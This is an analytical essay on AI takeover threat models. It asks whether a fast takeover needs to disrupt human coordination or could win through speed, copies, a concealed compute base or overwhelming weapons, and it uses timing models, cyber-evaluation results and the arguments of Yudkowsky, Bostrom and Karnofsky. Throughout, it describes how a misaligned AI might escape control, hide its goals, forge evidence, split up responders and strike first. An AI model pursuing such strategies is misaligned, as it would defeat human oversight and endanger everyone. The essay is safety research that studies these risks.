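# Whether a Fast AI Takeover Must Disrupt Human Coordination or Could Succeed Through Speed Alone

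## What is being asked, and the timing on which it turns

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible control over human society. The usual concern is with misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. A sufficiently capable misaligned system could have reason to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. A takeover counts as fast when the system goes from its first visible hostile act to irreversible control within days to months. In slow scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another because the systems are useful. Those scenarios are a separate subject, since the systems may never need to attack anyone.

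Writers disagree about what a fast AI takeover would require. Some describe an AI system that deceives, isolates or divides the people who could stop it, as in Joshua Clymer's fictional account of a takeover. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, describe attacks so sudden or overwhelming that human coordination would hardly matter. The disagreement affects policy because, if a takeover can succeed only by breaking up the human response, secure communications and ready-made joint plans would remove something it needs. If speed or superior weapons are enough, those preparations would help much less, and safety would depend almost entirely on preventing the attack.

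### Coordination, information control and decisive advantage

Coordination means that separate people, firms and governments act on a shared account of events and compatible plans. Both parts matter. Two governments may agree that an AI system is causing a wave of outages and still undo each other's work, if one cuts network links that the other needs to run its power stations. Or they may have good joint plans for a hostile AI and never use them, because each believes the other is attacking it.

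Information control is interference with what responders know or can tell one another. An AI system could hide or forge evidence, impersonate officials, divide responders or cut communications to make the response late, weak or misdirected.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology or other means large enough for an AI system to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). The definition leaves open what the lead consists of, which has caused some confusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what experts expect from advanced AI, lists capabilities that might confer such an advantage, including new weapons of mass destruction, drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation,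 and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. So an AI system might hold a decisive advantage partly because it can control information. A takeover could therefore succeed both because the system has a decisive advantage and because it disrupts the response, although people often argue as if these were rival explanations.

The advantage is also relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The advantage should also depend on the state of the opposition. A lead that would overwhelm governments that distrust one another and do not know what is happening could fall short against the same governments if they were forewarned and working together.

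### Four claims that people run together

People mean at least four things when they argue over whether a takeover needs to disrupt human coordination:

- Disruption is necessary. An attack that left people free to coordinate would fail.
- Disruption is helpful. It improves the odds of an attack that might succeed without it.
- Disruption is unnecessary because the attack is too fast. It would be over before people could coordinate.
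- Disruption is unnecessary because coordinated people would have no effective remedy. They could agree in good time about what was happening and still be unable to stop it.

Showing that deceiving the responders would help an AI system does not show that the system must deceive them. Detailed stories are especially likely to blur this distinction. A story in which forged evidence sets two countries against each other describes one way a takeover could go, but it doesn't show whether the attack would have failed if the forgery had not worked.

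The claim that attacks are too fast and the claim that no remedy exists lead to the same conclusion, but they need different evidence and call for different precautions. Engineers who design guard forces for sensitive sites already treat the two separately. *Between detection and neutralization*, a paper by Adams, Green and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes interruption, in which guards hear of an attack soon enough to engage the attackers, from neutralization, in which they defeat them. A defence needs both, so the probabilities multiply. Guards who arrive in time nine times out of ten but win only one fight in ten will stop 9 percent of attacks, and a perfect alarm would raise that only to 10 percent.

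Adams and colleagues add that interruption and neutralization both depend on communications, which designers often treat as a detail. An AI system that interfered with communications could delay responders and make those who still arrived on time less effective.

The evidence on remedies for an AI system that has already spread widely is discouraging. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics, shutting down the global Internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. It concludes that none is likely to be reliable, and that the first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect.

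That gives some support to the claim that no remedy exists, though less than it may seem. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and he assumed a system that is, or soon will be, distributed around the world. Measures that are useless against such a system might have worked when it occupied only a few buildings. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The claim that there is no remedy therefore often means that none will be left by the time people are ready to use it.

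Some of the remedies also depend on coordination. If the United States detonated nuclear weapons in space, other nuclear powers would probably think a nuclear war was starting unless it could credibly tell them what it was doing and why. Vermeer lists this communication among the conditions for using the measure at all. An AI system that could prevent it would largely remove the option.

To help determine which claim a scenario supports, we can ask whether the attack would still succeed if everyone with the power to act agreed, at the first sign of trouble, on what was happening and what to do. If it would fail, the scenario depends on people lacking time or agreement, and either speed or disruption could be the cause. If it would still succeed, the scenario depends on there being no remedy, and faster institutions or better communications would not have helped.

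### The timing model

Where a remedy does exist, the outcome depends on which of two periods is longer. In computer security, Winn Schwartau proposed a rule of thumb for this in 1999, which he called time-based security. A defence works if P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time needed to detect the attack and R is the time needed to react. His example is a raid on a jewellery shop. The robbers estimate that the police will take 120 seconds to arrive, and detection takes one more second. A window that holds for longer than 121 seconds therefore defeats the robbery, while a shop with no protective glass relies entirely on the police being quicker than the thieves. Schwartau also mentions that the robbers might cut the circuits on which the response depends, which is the simplest form of disruption.

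For an AI takeover the reaction needs finer divisions, because the responders have more to work out than the police do. Response time is the time that people need to detect an attack, attribute it, decide what to do and act effectively:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + action

On the other side stands exposed time, which runs from the first sign that people could notice to the point of no return. The point of no return is the moment after which no human action could restore human control. An attack outruns the response when

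exposed time < detection + attribution + decision + action

Attribution, or working out who or what is behind an attack, is a separate stage because much of the response depends on the answer. A government that suspects a foreign power will prepare for war with that power. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by AI agents. The participants found attribution a key need in shaping the international response. The decision stage can also be slow. In their 2025 review, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident of this kind should trigger an emergency response, so officials might spend the early days arguing about whether it was an emergency.

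The stages can take very different amounts of time. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which turns Schwartau's rule into a formal game between attacker and defender, opens with the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014. The co-pilot took the aircraft and told ground control that he had done so, so detection and attribution took almost no time. When he landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning, the Swiss Air Force could not provide an escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, and he had not needed to jam a radio or mislead anybody.

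Exposed time can begin before the first hostile act, because preparations may leave traces, such as computing power that nobody can account for or purchases with no obvious buyer. Two attacks might each involve a week of open hostility but have very different exposed times if one system had left traces for two months beforehand and the other had left none.

### An illustrative example

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an attack has an exposed time of 20 days, and people need 3 days to detect it, 7 to attribute it, 2 to decide on a response and 5 to carry it out, for a total of 17 days. They would then complete the response three days before the exposed time ends. The table shows this case and three variations on it.

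| Case | Exposed time | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 days | 3 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 17 days | In time by 3 days |
| Faster attack | 15 days | 17 days | Late by 2 days |
| Information control adds 5 days | 20 days | 22 days | Late by 2 days |
| Attack 2 days faster, response 2 days slower | 18 days | 19 days | Late by 1 day |

Shortening the attack by five days has the same effect as delaying the response by five days. Either lets the attack finish first, as does any combination of the two that exceeds the defenders' three-day margin. Speed and disruption are in this sense substitutes, so an AI system that can do more of one needs less of the other. Defenders likewise gain as much from attributing an attack a day sooner as from an obstacle that delays it by a day.

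Speed and disruption are only partial substitutes because each has limits. A takeover may involve physical work, such as building or seizing equipment, that can only be sped up so much. If the system's shortest possible exposed time were 60 days, speed alone could not beat a response that takes 17 days. Disruption would then be necessary, and information control would have to delay the response by more than 43 days. If the system could instead finish in 5 days, it would beat the 17-day response without interfering with anyone.

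Where an effective remedy exists, the dispute over necessity therefore depends on how the shortest exposed time an attack could achieve compares with the time people would take to respond if nobody interfered with them. Disruption is necessary unless the attack can be shorter than the undisturbed response. Anyone who asserts either view needs some estimate of both times, but much of the writing on AI takeover estimates neither.

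When the timing is uncertain, disruption could help a takeover even if it isn't necessary. An AI system that expected to finish two days ahead of the response, but might be wrong by a week, would have a reason to slow the responders down as a precaution. But if an official recognized a forged message as fake, it would become evidence of the attack, perhaps the clearest so far. Interfering too early could therefore lengthen exposed time by more than it delays the response.

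### Concealment and disruption

Concealment means avoiding notice before an attack. It shortens exposed time without slowing the response, whereas information control acts on the response side of the inequality. Suppose that in the starting case above, the first five of the twenty days contained only faint signs of preparation, and that a more careful system would have left none. Exposed time would then fall to 15 days. The responders would still communicate freely, trust one another and need 17 days, but they would start later and finish two days too late.

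Many of the standard scenarios require only concealment. In what Sotala calls the classic takeover, an AI system escapes its developers' control, secretly acquires influence and resources, and then strikes. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a superintelligent system acts cooperatively until it suddenly turns on people. Feigned cooperation is deception, but deceiving developers about the system's intentions does not by itself interfere with anyone's ability to respond once those intentions are plain. The claim that a takeover requires deception therefore does not imply that it requires disruption.

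The two kinds of takeover call for different defenses. Better monitoring of AI systems and the computing power they use can help counter a takeover that depends on secrecy, while reliable communications and rehearsed plans can help counter one that depends on disrupting the human response. Showing that every fast scenario involves some secrecy would support spending money on monitoring, but not spending the same money on emergency channels between governments.

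Ordinary computer intrusions give some idea of how much time an attacker can gain just by staying hidden. Farhang and Grossklags examined a public database of security incidents up to 2016 and found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software that recorded the exact time to discovery. Discovery took about 198 days on average, and victims discovered only a third of the attacks within 60 days. These numbers deserve caution because the 150 cases came from 1,795 relevant incidents, most of which had no usable figure. The comparison is also limited, since a data thief can stay hidden for good, whereas an AI system trying to take control of the world has to reveal itself at some stage. Some victims probably also had evidence of the intrusion in their records that nobody read. Exposed time begins once such evidence exists, so the delay after that is slow detection rather than successful concealment.

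Some acts could fall under either heading, depending on whether they delay the first sign of danger or hinder the people who respond to it. Erasing a record is concealment if no one has looked for it yet, but information control if it happens during an investigation. An AI system might also spend a year encouraging distrust between two governments so that they would fail to cooperate later. That is disruption, even though it comes before the attack, because it slows people once they have seen the danger.

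### Where the model is too simple

Adding up the four stages gives the right total only if people complete each one before starting the next, and in an emergency they often would not. An operator may disconnect a failing system long before knowing who attacked it. In the illustrative case, a response that skipped attribution would take 10 days instead of 17, soon enough to defeat even the 15-day attack, but it would be more likely to hit the wrong target. The result of the whole comparison could therefore depend on how much of a response can safely go ahead without attribution, which presumably differs between switching off a data centre and launching a military strike.

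A partial response that could not stop an attack by itself can also delay it long enough for a full response to succeed. Suppose that on the sixth day of the 15-day attack, some network operators isolate part of their equipment, which delays the AI system by four days. The point of no return moves to day 19, so the full response on day 17 arrives in time. The model covers this case only if defenders can change the exposed time during the attack. It handles a misdirected response even less well. If information control leads governments to act promptly against the wrong party, the sum of the four stages may still appear short enough to stop the attack.

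A harder problem is that the point of no return may be visible only afterwards. People living through the 15-day attack would notice nothing special about day 15 and would keep carrying out a plan that could no longer work. They might also give up while they still had a chance. Nobody could measure exposed time during an attack, and estimates made beforehand have to rely on analogy and guesses about what future systems will be able to do. The AI system would also have to guess when its position had become secure. Sotala points out that a system with rivals might not wait until it was confident. If another AI system seemed likely to move first, even a poor chance of success now could look better than a worse one later.

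Finally, the model measures loss of control, not harm. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills ten million people or more. An AI system could have such a lead without being able to take over. In one of his scenarios, several AI systems attack early, against poor odds, and people contain them. Under this model, every one of those responses is in time, even though the catastrophe still happens.

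## How far speed and numbers alone could carry a takeover

Suppose a misaligned AI system has no new weapon. It reasons about as well as a capable person, but it thinks much faster and can run many copies of itself. Those advantages might let it finish an attack before people could respond, even if it did nothing to interfere with them.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) makes the general case that people could lose control because events move too fast. It compares their situation to that of a driver who has to stop suddenly. The car travels some distance while the driver reacts and more while it brakes. Better brakes shorten only the second distance, so a driver with no time to react will crash even with perfect brakes. People overseeing AI also need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose what to do. If AI makes events move fast enough,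 their choices will have a negligible effect, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them. In the timing model, detection, attribution and decision correspond to the reaction distance, and action corresponds to braking.

AI Impacts considers several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and AI may also speed up the development of better AI, the invention of other technologies and changes in society. Only the speed at which AI systems act directly affects how long an attack would take. Faster AI development shortens the time between the first worrying incidents and the arrival of a system that could attempt a takeover.

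The same page lists several counterarguments, including that AI would make it faster to detect and respond to dangers. Which side would gain more depends on what faster thought can speed up.

### Thinking time and physical time

A plan takes some time to think through and some time to carry out in the world. If only the thinking gets faster, then

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + physical time

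Thinking time here means the time a person would need for the same reasoning. Physical time is the time taken by steps that faster thinking can't shorten, such as shipping a machine, growing a cell culture or waiting for a supplier to answer. The table applies the formula to two invented plans that would each take 100 days at human speed.

| Speed of thought | 60 days of thinking, 40 of physical work | 95 days of thinking, 5 of physical work |
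|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 days | 100 days |
| 5 times faster | 52 days | 24 days |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 days | 6 days |
| 1,000 times faster | 40.1 days | 5.1 days |

At 1,000 times human speed, 60 days of thinking take less than an hour and a half, but the plan with 40 days of physical work still takes at least 40 days. Faster thinking alone could therefore make that 100-day plan at most two and a half times faster. The 100-day plan with only 5 days of physical work could become up to 20 times faster. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program can gain from extra processors.

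In the earlier example, people needed 17 days to respond. An AI system thinking 1,000 times faster than a person could finish the plan that relies more on thinking well before then. At five times human speed, it would need 24 days and would be too late. Whether an AI system would win through speed therefore depends on how much faster it thinks as well as on the kind of plan.

These comparisons treat the whole plan as visible, which probably overstates how long the AI system would be exposed, because thinking leaves far fewer traces than buying equipment or putting up buildings. A system that planned in secret for 95 days and then did 5 days of visible work would be exposed for no longer than one that planned in two hours and then did the same work. Faster thinking shortens the exposed time only if the system still has a lot of thinking to do after people could notice the attack, as it would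 if the defenders did something unexpected. Speed may therefore help more with adapting to resistance than with drawing up the plan.

Extra copies can also shorten physical work if the work can be divided among teams. Suppose 30 of the 40 days of physical work consist of jobs that ten teams could do in parallel. The teams would finish those jobs in 3 days. If each step in the other ten days had to wait for the one before it, those days could not be shortened, and the physical work would take 13 days in total. More teams and sites also mean more people who might become suspicious, so exposed time could begin earlier.

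Breaking into computer systems is similar to the plan with 5 days of physical work, and often requires much less physical work. A whole campaign of such attacks is probably slower. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Laboratory work is somewhere in the middle, since organisms grow at their own pace and the result of one experiment often determines the next one.

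Factories and large machines are among the slowest things to build. The American aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen to get from initial design to production at scale. These are poor estimates of physical time, because they include years of meetings, budget disputes and human design work that an AI system might avoid. Nobody knows how long the work would take without them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) gives the wartime example of the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world.

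The formula applies to defenders as well. If AI tools made detection and attribution ten times faster in the 17-day example, those stages would take one day instead of ten, and the whole response would take eight. The defenders would then finish well before the 24-day plan but still after the 5.1-day one. They would also have to trust their AI tools while suspecting an AI system of the attack. However, Wu argues that it usually takes less time to acquire the means to counter a bid for domination than the means to dominate. He has rival AI systems in mind, but the point should hold for people too.

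### How quickly current systems work

The best-known measurements of AI progress are the "time horizons" that METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. They measure the difficulty of the tasks models can manage, not their speed, and use human working time as the unit of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself might finish in ten minutes. A model whose horizon doubles can do longer tasks, but it may not act any faster.

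METR roughly estimates that AI agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and look up less. It does not report exact times, which vary widely with the computing provider and the set-up. A speedup of several times is closer to the table's second row than to its last, although a system might still gain a lot from running many copies at once.

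Time horizons matter for a takeover because they indicate how much connected work a system can do without help. But success half the time isn't enough for a long plan. If a plan had ten independent steps and the system had a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each, the whole plan would work about once in a thousand attempts. At 98 percent per step, it would work about 82 percent of the time. In a January note, METR (2026) remarks that some tasks need at least 98 percent reliability before people can hand them to AI, and that measuring horizons at 99 percent would take far larger and better benchmarks than exist.

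The same note shows that time horizons vary greatly with the kind of task. METR estimated the software time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a wide margin of error. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another Anthropic model, was about two minutes. An AI system that cannot do physical work well has to use people or specialised machines, which may be slower than it planned for.

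The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can carry out a whole attack on a computer network by themselves. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

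AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. These networks were small and had no active defenders. The models started with access to them and were not penalized for setting off alarms. The 20 hours are human working time, so the result shows that a model could do the work but not how quickly.

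AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, "Zero Energy", and expected no model released in 2026 to pass it. Unlike the earlier tests, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

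Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to crack the range and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An attack on one network that takes less than a day is shorter than most stages of a human response. Copies of a model could also attack many networks at once. At the median cost of $168 a run, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, and with enough computing power they would take hardly longer than one.

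But Zero Energy tested the models' speed against a network with automated protection and no security team. The network was small, one of its standard protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that the result does not show a model could evade a capable team. It did think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves.

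Controlling a network also does not give an attacker control of the people who own it. They can disconnect equipment, restore backups and rebuild, and the Centre advises organisations to prepare to do so. Intrusion alone could therefore bring an attack to the point of no return only if it gave the AI system control of something that people could not disconnect or replace in time. The test results make a fast digital start to an attack much more plausible, but they provide little evidence about how the attack would end.

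### Whether more thinking speeds up research

An AI system that could not win with existing tools might try to invent better ones, but critics of takeover scenarios doubt that having enough fast thinkers would let it pack decades of research into months. They point out that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and that funding and the number of researchers have also risen steeply, without an obvious acceleration of scientific or economic progress. On this view, research needs intelligence and labour, but its pace may often be limited by the quality of the data that instruments can collect, or by the need for earlier ideas before the next one makes sense. Different researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that the discovery was not possible until those conditions were met.

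The critics also reject a popular comparison with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human players of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. The rules of Go are fixed and a player can see the whole board, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. Scientists cannot do research this way, because they have to observe the world to get their answers.

The growth in published papers is suggestive but not decisive, because later discoveries may be harder, in which case progress might have slowed without the extra researchers. The objection about experiments is stronger because it concerns the physical time in the formula. Experiments are also the AI's bottleneck in Clymer's story.

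The usual reply is that physical work can also take less time. An AI system could replace some experiments with simulations, run many of the others in parallel, and choose better experiments to run. An engineer who understands a problem well needs fewer trials than a beginner, and a far more capable system might need fewer still. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each of which takes four days and depends on the one before. Running more experiments in each round would not shorten the 40 days. If better hypotheses reduced the ten rounds to four, the project would take 16 days, and if simulation replaced two of those four, it would take 8.

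How far simulation can replace slow experiments must differ between fields. Simulations need accurate data, which somebody has to collect first. For a poorly understood organism or material, a simulation may be of little use until the slow experiments are over. But an AI system looking for an advantage would not have to speed up all of science. It could concentrate on whichever technology needed the least testing.

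AI research offers the best current evidence, since AI systems now do a good deal of it. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this estimate very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that they were working up to 12 times faster.

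METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for a company. Still, given the formula, we would expect a gap like the one between 12 and 2. If AI made some tasks 12 times faster but only doubled the overall pace, the tasks it did not speed up took about 45 percent of the original working time.

That share could shrink as AI takes over more of the work. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the following twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Readers cannot check its reasoning about obstacles because Anthropic had it redacted, along with most of METR's key evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the findings, includes a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves,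 less than a year away.

Other recent results suggest that judgment remains a weak point. In METR's update of November 2026, models had to design new tests of AI capability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that models manage far shorter tasks in the company's everyday research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Choosing the right experiment takes judgment, so a system with this weakness would struggle to reduce the number of rounds. Progress could remove the weakness. But AI research is also an unusually favourable case, because most of its experiments run on computers. A doubling there is weak evidence of how much AI could speed up work that depends on living cells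 or new factories.

### Numbers and a secure base

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if they were numerous, worked together and had somewhere safe to operate.

He estimates their numbers from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that a system able to do any job a person could do remotely takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for one year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them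 more efficiently, so their number might soon reach the billions.

The calculation assumes that whoever trained the system could afford to use as much computing power again to run copies of it. Karnofsky thinks the money would become available once the system had proved its worth. The calculation also assumes that each copy can do a person's job, which current models can't reliably do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A hundred million copies of a system that makes the same mistakes would be a much weaker force than a hundred million people.

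Numbers alone would not protect the copies either. Karnofsky accepts that if everyone realised what the AI systems were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The systems therefore need a base that is safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property and computers for them, make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work, or get a government to protect them. From the base they could multiply and build up military power, until AI systems around the world joined in an open attack.

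People fail to act together at some points in this account, but not all. As the AI systems multiply, there are isolated incidents of misbehaviour, but the world keeps using AI. Hiding the base could work even against people who would cooperate perfectly if they knew about it. A government that shelters the base, however, is failing to cooperate with everyone else. Karnofsky expects the base's full scale and purpose to remain unclear even once people can see it, and that would make it slower to work out who is responsible and decide what to do.

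Other steps would work even against united people. The base might be able to do enough damage in return to make them reluctant to attack, as some small countries can today. People could switch off the AI systems they still controlled, but they would lose the work those systems did, while the base would keep the work of its own systems.

If all humans agreed to stop the attack early on, it would fail, by Karnofsky's own account of why a base is necessary. If the base became large, well defended and widely dispersed, the attack might succeed even against full human agreement. Numbers could make up for a lack of superior intelligence, but until the base is secure, the attack still depends on people not noticing it or not agreeing to stop it.

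Karnofsky doubts that warning signs would let people stop the takeover in time. He compares the danger with civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison could also favour the defenders, who might unite just as suddenly. Almost everyone would have a reason to resist an AI takeover, unlike a civil war, which divides the population. But people have often failed to cooperate on global problems in which nearly everyone had a stake. Karnofsky's account also requires the AI systems to cooperate with one another. Systems from the same developer might well do so, but systems with different goals could betray each other or bargain with people.

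Using less AI would not necessarily remove the danger. If people ran few AI systems and left most of the world's computers to other uses, a single escaped system could rent or break into those computers and would have few rivals. It would still need time to copy itself, and it would have to do so unnoticed.

Building up a base could take months or years, so the takeover would be fast only in the sense that its openly hostile part was short. People who recognised the preparations would have a long time to act while the AI systems were still exposed. Even from a secure base, the AI systems would still have to overcome the world's armed forces. Karnofsky suggests that they might manufacture military equipment in overwhelming quantities, but factories and supply chains would again slow them down. He also suggests that they might disable or take over other people's equipment through computer intrusion.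 This is where current systems are fastest, but nobody has shown that they can outpace capable defenders. Finally, he suggests that they might develop extremely powerful weapons, but the takeover would then depend on those weapons as well as on speed and numbers.

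## Weapons that would leave no time to respond

A weapon that killed everyone at once would complete a takeover before anyone could respond, however well people had prepared to work together. The best-known argument that an AI system could build such a weapon is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of MIRI, the research institute he helped found.

### A strike without warning

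Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonably good connection to the outside world would have little difficulty acquiring overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is self-replicating nanomachines that spread around the world unnoticed and kill on a timer. He writes that losing a conflict with such a system looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

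Yudkowsky presents the example as a lower bound, not a forecast. If a person can think of a method that physics permits, a far more intelligent system should do at least as well, probably by some other means. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, illustrate the difference with someone in 1825 who might have correctly worked out that explosives could become at least ten times as powerful, yet had no idea of nuclear weapons. They also take lower bounds from nature. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and some species copy themselves within hours, so tiny self-copying machines are clearly possible. It is less clear that anyone could design better ones to specification.

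In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a sudden attack comes at the end of a longer sequence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the sequence in four phases. Researchers first build an AI system that can help to improve itself. The system then takes over that work and becomes far more capable than people. In the third phase, covert preparation, it plans for the long term, pretends to cooperate and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it acts openly because it no longer needs secrecy, perhaps beginning with a strike that kills everyone who might oppose it, using a weapon that could already be in place around the world.

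Bostrom also considers systems that gain power by hijacking politics, biasing the information people receive or taking over existing weapons. These methods would not require a system to invent anything new, but he thinks they may be needlessly slow. On his account, interfering with what people know is one option among several, and not the one a very capable system would be most likely to choose.

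In another of his variants, a system that was sure people could not interfere might start building without any strike, and cover the Earth with power plants and computers within days or weeks. People would die because they had nowhere left to live. They might have time to agree on what was happening, but they would have no way to stop it.

Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" comes close to guaranteeing this result. A system has a superpower in technology research only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so even a united humanity would be worse at research. But the definition doesn't show that any system will reach that level. In a review of the book quoted in the reading guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase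 in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increase before it had no such effect, and suggests that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

### What the system would still have to do in secret

After a strike that killed everyone, nobody would be left to respond or to use emergency channels between governments. The AI would be exposed to a response only while it prepared the strike. In the earlier example, where people needed 17 days to respond, they could still act in time if they had an effective remedy and recognised the preparations at least 17 days before the strike, however fast the strike itself was.

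This kind of attack therefore depends far more on concealment than on disrupting a response. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system to hide its real goals until it is nearly certain to win once it acts openly. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, a short statement about artificial superintelligence, likewise expects the system to act covertly until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. It adds that any visible activity before then would probably serve to sow chaos or distract important people. So even writers who think a strike would leave no time to respond expect that some disruption might help beforehand.

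The weapon would also have to work at full scale the first time. An AI system could hide small tests, but they would not show whether the weapon had reached nearly everyone or whether every part of it would act at the same moment. If it missed only 1 percent of eight billion people, 80 million would survive. They would know that something had attacked them, but their ability to respond would depend on what else the system already controlled.

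Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who try to use a powerful AI system for an enormous task. He writes that they would not get a thousand failed attempts, because others would notice. He concludes that any system capable of such a task must be good at getting unfamiliar things right with little practice. If so, the same ability would help a hostile system manage without a full-scale test.

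He also argues that, in theory, a small amount of evidence could be enough to learn a great deal. The answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty perfectly chosen questions could pick out one design from about a million. But each experiment would still take time, and the method works only if the right design is among the million.

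### The dispute over nanotechnology

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's example in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's name for the machines, and titotal found no scientific literature that used it. But a small group of researchers had been working since the early 2000s toward a related technology, tiny factories that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including more factories. They planned to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. They never completed the first stage, and titotal could find hardly any work on the subject after 2013.

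Almost all of the group's work was theoretical. The only experimenters, Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group anywhere had imaged the surface the team needed to work on, and without an image the team could not tell whether they had placed an atom correctly. Until somebody solved that problem, years of calculations about the best tool for placing atoms could not help anyone build anything. As titotal remarks, theorists easily miss practical obstacles like this.

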